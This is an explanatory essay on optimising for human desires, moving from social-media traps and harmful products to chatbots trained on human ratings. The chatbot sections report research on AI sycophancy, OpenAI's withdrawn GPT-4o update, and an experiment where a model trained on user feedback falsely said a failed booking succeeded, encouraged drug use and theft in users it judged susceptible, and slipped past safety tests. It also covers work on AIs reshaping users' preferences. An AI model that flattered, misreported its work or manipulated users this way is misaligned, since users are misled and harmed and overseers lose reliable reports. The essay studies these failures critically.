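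In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms, and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. We can infer little about the typical user from a verdict on one person's injuries, but the case raises the question of which features are at fault. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing features that people would choose in advance from those they use in the moment but would rather not have. Both kinds keep people on the app for longer, so an optimiser that targets viewing time can't distinguish between them.

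### A platform that its users would pay to remove

Economists find large benefits when they ask people how much money they would accept to leave a platform while everyone else stays. But being the only student without Instagram is very different from living in a world where it never existed.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks, and Instagram users wanted $47. But users would pay an average of $24 to have all participating students at their university, including themselves, deactivate TikTok at the same time, and $6 for the same with Instagram. Students who didn't use the platforms would pay more.

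Together, these averages for TikTok show the trap. Suppose a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok is worth $0 to a student who now uses it. A month in which everybody uses it, including her, is then worth −$24 to her. If she alone leaves, she loses another $55, for a total of −$79. Each student is therefore right to stay as long as the others do. A machine that satisfied every student's request separately would give them all TikTok, and would leave them worse off on average than if it had given it to nobody.

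This can happen without temptation. Donaldson (2026) explains in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that platforms can keep their users by making it worse to leave than to stay. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they still used a platform they wished would go away, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users gave the fear of missing out as their main reason.

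The evidence has some weaknesses. College students may worry about being left out more than most people do. The plan they were considering might also never happen, since the researchers would carry it out only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. And the answers aren't entirely consistent. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a campus-wide deactivation, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a month off rather than a permanent end.

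Social media is probably not the only trap of this kind. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without any of them. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These questions involved no money, so the answers are weaker evidence than the experiment with students, but they fit the common complaint that people buy expensive things mainly to keep up with each other.

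Traps of this kind can arise from perfectly good desires, such as a student's desire to be where her friends are. They show that a machine could know every person's desires exactly and still produce something most of them would reject, if it worked out what to give each person while taking everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Parents have found one way round this with a pledge called Wait Until 8th. They promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only once ten families in the same school year have signed. A powerful optimiser could arrange such agreements much more easily than parents can, if its target included what people would choose together.

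### The products that nobody regrets

Cigarettes, OxyContin, junk food and social media are well known partly because they went wrong, so judging satisfied demand by these four is likely to make it look worse than it is. Spectacles, anaesthetics, refrigerators and running water also met an enormous demand, and hardly anyone wishes them away. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked their students about map apps, only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. If asked about everything they had bought in the last century, people would surely say they were glad of most of it.

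The notorious cases may also be less harmful than their reputation suggests. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The experiments with adults also point to modest effects. In *Digital addiction*, neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety taken separately, and most of the improvement came from better concentration. Experiments lasting a few weeks could miss harms that build up slowly or affect a whole school at once, but people who think these harms are large still have to show that they are.

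This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that satisfying desires generally turns out badly. It is less reassuring about a powerful optimiser, because such a machine may not make things like the average product. People use a map app only until they arrive, and a much better app wouldn't make them drive much farther. Companies that earn money by the packet or the minute profit most from recurring wants, so they have worked hard to find and strengthen them. A machine that searched harder for sales would probably go further in that direction and produce more things like cigarettes, whereas one that aimed at what people would endorse on reflection would be more likely to produce things like refrigerators.

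### How long correction took

Defenders of our desires can also point out that people have often corrected these mistakes. In the United States, the share of adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. The country now has more former smokers than current smokers. By May 2026, according to Allcott and colleagues, at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools, and 31 of these laws dated from 2025 or 2026.

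Drugs that reduce appetite have done something similar for food. In a trial published in 2021, people taking semaglutide, one of these drugs, lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. By 2025, about 12% of American adults told the polling company Gallup that they were using such injections to lose weight, and the obesity rate in its surveys had fallen from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0%. Millions of people are paying for drugs that make them want less food. This is the clearest sign that they reject the results of their appetites, but it also suggests that people can act on their considered judgement if they have the means. The drugs have side effects, many people can't afford them, and those who stop usually regain much of the weight.

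However, correction has been slow. Factories were rolling cigarettes by machine in the 1880s, large studies in Britain and the United States linked them to lung cancer in 1950, and American smoking began its long decline only in the mid-1960s. Reports of widespread OxyContin abuse had appeared by 2000, four years after its launch, but American overdose deaths didn't fall sharply until 2024. Facebook opened in 2004, and the first jury verdict on addictive design came 22 years later. *Towards unified global action on ultra-processed foods* (2025), the third paper in the *Lancet* series, compares current food policy with the early stages of tobacco control decades ago.

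Some of this delay was avoidable, since companies concealed what they knew and lobbied against restrictions. Better technology could also speed up the search for remedies, as it did with the appetite drugs. But some harms take a long time to appear, however clever the researchers are. Suppose a product causes a disease after 20 years of use. If it spreads steadily through a population over 40 years, half the population is using it when the first cases appear, but they have used it for only 10 years on average, so most of them can still stop in time. If it reaches everyone in the first year, they have all used it for more than 19 years by then. A powerful optimiser might foresee the disease, but if it doesn't, supplying everyone so quickly removes the chance to learn from the earliest users.

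People also detected these harms by comparing those who had the product with those who didn't. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and Alpert and colleagues could measure the effect of OxyContin's marketing only because an old rule about paperwork had kept most of it out of five states. Bursztyn and colleagues had to ask students to imagine a campus without TikTok, because they couldn't find a comparable one that had never had it. An optimiser that served everyone at once would leave no group without it to compare against, and if it also changed what people thought worth complaining about, there might be nobody who could tell that anything had gone wrong. A company that updates a chatbot for all its users on the same day also leaves no comparison group. Developers could hold a change back from some people for long enough to see how the others fare, but a company whose competitors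 don't wait would lose customers.

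## Whether machines trained on human approval serve people

Chatbot developers learn what people like by asking them to rate answers, rather than inferring it from sales. They then train their models to give answers that earn high ratings. Hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots, which makes them the largest trial so far of machines that optimise for human approval.

### How a rating becomes a habit

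A language model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

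Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his business plan, which has a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and another points out the flaw, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer the praise. A reward model fitted to these ratings scores the praise higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that maximised its score would praise such plans every time, not 60% of the time. If developers add the usual penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, with strength β, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.41/β). If the chatbot used to praise half of these plans and β is 0.1, it now praises about 98% of them, even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred criticism.

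Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An early and influential study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more favourable feedback if the user said they liked it or had written it. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned a correct answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user said they weren't sure.

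To find out whether the ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The researchers then tested cases where truth and agreement with the user conflict.

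"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) compared three replies to each of 266 common misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive defence of the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the defence to the bare correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the defence to the explained correction 45% of the time. Human raters usually chose the explained correction over the defence, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

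These raters didn't hold the misconceptions, so the defence didn't flatter them. They also couldn't look anything up. When they chose a false answer, they had probably just failed to notice it was false. In these cases the ratings were a poor measure of what people wanted, and better-informed raters would have made them more accurate.

### Flattery before the ratings

Ratings can't be the whole cause of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines its origins in three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, every model scored at least 92% as high before any training on preferences as it did afterwards. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points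 on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples is more to blame than users' preferences.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, agree that sycophancy has more than one origin. Across 13 versions of models from five families, they found that models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite on their own version of this test, in which models trained only to predict text gave way more often than the finished ones. The two groups measured the behaviour differently, and it isn't yet clear which measure is better.

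These results weaken the case against ratings, but they don't rule out problems with human approval. People also choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning, based on which answers they think are good. Some of those examples come from older chatbots, which may have learned to flatter from earlier ratings. Results from three small models also can't show what happens when a company trains on live reactions from its own users, as OpenAI did in 2025.

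### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

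OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It suspects that the ratings made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

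OpenAI had also tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and managers had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model that users liked. They released it, which OpenAI now says was the wrong decision.

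The thumbs ratings therefore misled OpenAI twice, first as a training signal and then as part of the test meant to catch bad training. The theorems on proxies would lead one to expect this, since a measure that helps choose the model can't also provide an independent check on it. The testers' judgement was useful partly because nobody had trained the model to please them.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user rates an answer seconds after reading it, before she has acted on it by, say, quitting her job or sending an angry message. If many users came to dislike the flattery within days, their thumbs-up ratings recorded a first reaction that they later rejected. But OpenAI hasn't published how many of the people who pressed thumbs-up later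 changed their minds, and the loudest complaints may have come from other people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides better evidence on how flattery affects people. The researchers gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

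Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

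The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot took their side about as often as commercial models do.

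| Effect of the flattering version, compared with the critical one | First imagined quarrels | Second imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far people felt they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. Half the participants in the second experiment believed a human had written the reply. Those who knew it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

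The experiments have some limits. They compared support with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the flattering chatbot would have given them the better advice. All three experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a single exchange. Even so, a machine trained on these participants' ratings would learn to take their side, whether or not they were right.

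Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so their ratings don't necessarily show that people want flattery. Somebody who praises an adviser for being objective presumably wanted an objective adviser and thought she had found one. If so, her rating rests on a false belief, just as a patient's liking for OxyContin in 1998 might have rested on what her doctor had told her about addiction. Cheng and colleagues didn't tell participants which version they had used and then ask them to rate it again, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds.

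### Companions and dependence

Companies sell chatbots to people who want a friend more than advice. In August 2026, Yutong Zhang and her colleagues at Stanford University published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of people who use one such service, Character.AI. They surveyed 1,131 American adults and analysed 464,687 messages from 237 of them, according to Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026). PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service. But about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, and users sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the conversations they shared.

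People with few friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the chatbots for company, and they also tended to be lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. Low well-being was associated with using a chatbot as an emotional substitute for people. El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) points out that heavy use did not always go with low well-being. Zhang said that AI may not be the source of these people's problems but may not make them happier either.

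Her caution is justified, because lonely people have more reason to want a companion. Suppose that people who take up companion chatbots start out 3 points lonelier than everyone else, and that the chatbots make them 1 point less lonely. In a survey, users would still be 2 points lonelier than non-users, so a helpful product would look harmful. *AIコンパニオン利用者は幸福感が高い傾向 孤独な人ほど効果大か* (Raymond, 2026) describes a survey of 14,721 Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions were slightly happier than those who didn't, and the link was strongest among the lonely. That doesn't show that the companions made people happier, since happier people may be readier to try new things.

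Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, cites a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Those who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and those who were lonelier came to use them more. The same article reports that in short experiments, a session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. These findings are compatible, since a companion may relieve loneliness for a while and still worsen it over time.

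The most worrying cases are the hardest to generalise from. Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who described their use of chatbots as an addiction, and traced the attraction to what they called the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users could get exactly what they wanted with hardly any effort. Another group analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of whom had become deluded. In many of the nearly 400,000 messages, the chatbot encouraged the user's grand ideas or claimed to be conscious.

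People who post about being addicted are a self-selected group, and the researchers chose the 19 because something had gone wrong. Such studies can describe how a person gets into trouble, but not how many do. They also can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Some of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT would become deluded each year anyway, and some of those would talk to it about their delusions.

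A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of attachment and addiction to chatbots and concluded, for related reasons, that they don't establish either. People who use a chatbot a great deal and miss it when it is gone may just like it a lot. To show addiction, researchers would need evidence that people keep using a chatbot despite serious harm and fail when they try to stop. But weak studies don't show that the problem is rare, and the review doesn't refute the individual cases.

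In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled out self-selection by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time with them. The difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they resumed using AI. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred, so the finding needs repeating. The participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have made a special effort to see people.

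For 84% of these people, the most frequent use of AI was getting work done, not company. During the break, participants asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT, and so spent time together. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet isn't usually trying to see less of her colleagues. But if the chatbot meets every request for help, she loses a reason to talk to them, and none of her ratings will reflect that loss.

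### When the optimiser changes the desire

Companion chatbots may already be changing people's preferences by accident, as Russell warned that machines might. Researchers at Aalto University compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before they started using the chatbot and the year after. According to Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*, the users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that constant, undemanding support makes human relationships seem messy and tiring, until people stop seeking them out. Someone changed in this way might sincerely prefer the chatbot to human company.

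Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Their model includes the person's preferences among the things that a machine's actions can alter. In one of their examples, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, and one exposure is enough to make him a conspiracy theorist. Each day, the original Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. The altered Bob values being left alone at −100 and being shown them at 100. Over ten days, the totals are as follows:

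| What the system does | Total as Bob feels it each day | Total by his original preferences | Total by his altered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it counts a loss of 100 on the first day and a gain of 100 on each of the next nine, for a net gain of 800. So it converts him, although he would have objected strongly if asked beforehand. He is delighted at the end, so a survey taken then would not reveal a problem.

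The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the altered Bob got only 5 a day from conspiracy theories, leaving him alone would always score higher. Changing people raises the machine's score only when the changed people are easier to satisfy, but a powerful optimiser would search for those changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where one irreversible change is possible, a machine that looks far enough ahead will make the change if it raises average satisfaction at all, however far satisfaction falls at first.

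One could try to prevent this by choosing a different set of preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find fault with all of them:

- If the machine follows Bob's original preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when they meet, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.
- If it follows his final preferences, it converts him even when it has only one day to do it.
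- If it looks only one or two days ahead, converting him isn't worth the cost. But a short-sighted machine will feed people clickbait, which pays off at once and damages their trust later.
- If it acts only when both versions of Bob would be at least as happy as if it had done nothing, it does nothing at all.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with exactly the same numbers, that challenges the intuition that the original Bob is obviously the one to listen to. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana hates being nudged, but the energetic Diana whom the nudge would produce is glad of it and wants more nudges in future. Many people who side with the original Bob will side with the altered Diana, so the numbers leave out what they care about. Presumably they care about how the change happens and whether it leaves the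 person better informed and more capable. A machine would have to represent these things separately from satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people routinely help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback does in practice. They rewarded a small, safety-trained model for thumbs-up from users simulated by another language model. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its attempt to book a flight failed, it told the user the booking had gone through, because users tended to react badly to news of an error.

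The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 20 would involve a susceptible user, so someone who checked the average answer would probably think the model was fine. Standard tests for sycophancy also mostly missed the change.

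Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. When another AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling. Adding ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its actions as good for the user.

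Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users, not how common they are. They acknowledge that some of the details are unrealistic. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience of it. But less than six months later, OpenAI added a similar signal from real users to its training, and some real users do reward a chatbot for agreeing with them when they are unwell.

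This experiment also blurs the difference between misreporting a desire and having a bad one. The man who is lied to about his flight wanted a ticket, so his thumbs-up was a mistake. But a man who longs to take a drug again and rewards the chatbot for encouraging him may be accurately reporting what he wants at that moment.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that developers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and limit how a machine may change them. The paper divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister may want to hear that she was right. She may also have the goal of making peace before Christmas, think of herself as a good sister, and value kindness. A flattering chatbot tells her she was right, which satisfies the short-term want but undermines the other three layers.

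One of the proposed limits would count against this. Let D measure how far the layers pull her in different directions at each moment. The machine may act only in ways that keep the total

Σ γᵗ · D

below some tolerance, where γ (at most 1) can give less weight to conflict in the distant future. Another limit requires that the person, looking back with the preferences she ends up with, should not wish that things had gone differently.

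The second limit would not have protected Bob, because by the end he had no regrets. The first might not help either, if the machine changed all four layers so that they agreed. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, which concern manipulation and whether the person's beliefs still follow the evidence. These seem to be the right things to limit, but somebody has to decide how to measure them and how much influence is too much. A company that profits from the influence is badly placed to do so. The paper sketches a research programme, and nobody has yet trained a large model this way.

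### What developers have changed since

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time on a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Anthropic, whose constitution forbids Claude to tell even white lies, reported in December that its newest models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than one it had released a few months earlier.

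These are large improvements, but each company designed its own test, and the results depend heavily on what a test counts as sycophancy. The finished models that Yang and colleagues examined in 2026 scored from 43% to 94%. During the later stages of training, one of them became less likely to abandon a correct answer, but it still agreed with users' political and philosophical opinions 92% of the time. These models are much smaller than the ones most people use. Giving way on a fact is easier to detect than taking someone's side in a quarrel, because a developer can look up the fact. Companies may therefore have made the most progress on flattery about facts, which is the least important kind.

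Training on people's approval needn't produce a flatterer. OpenAI's main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy before the update weakened it, and Sharma and colleagues got Claude 2's reward model to score more truthful answers higher just by adding a request for the truth. Much of the failure lay in the ratings, in the sense that developers chose which reactions to collect, when to collect them and how much weight to give them.

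But some people do seem to want the flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. They knew both models well enough to know what they were asking for, though they may have valued GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement. A chatbot can be warm without telling users they are right, and Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone made no difference to how people judged their own conduct.

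Researchers could separate these explanations by letting people choose in advance. They could show each person a month of flattering and critical replies to her own questions, tell her how each kind tends to affect people's judgement, and ask which she wants from now on. If most people chose flattery, measuring their desires more accurately would make the problem worse. The answer might also depend on timing. Someone who would once have chosen critical replies may prefer flattery after two years with a chatbot that always takes her side, so the fairest time to ask is before she starts using one.
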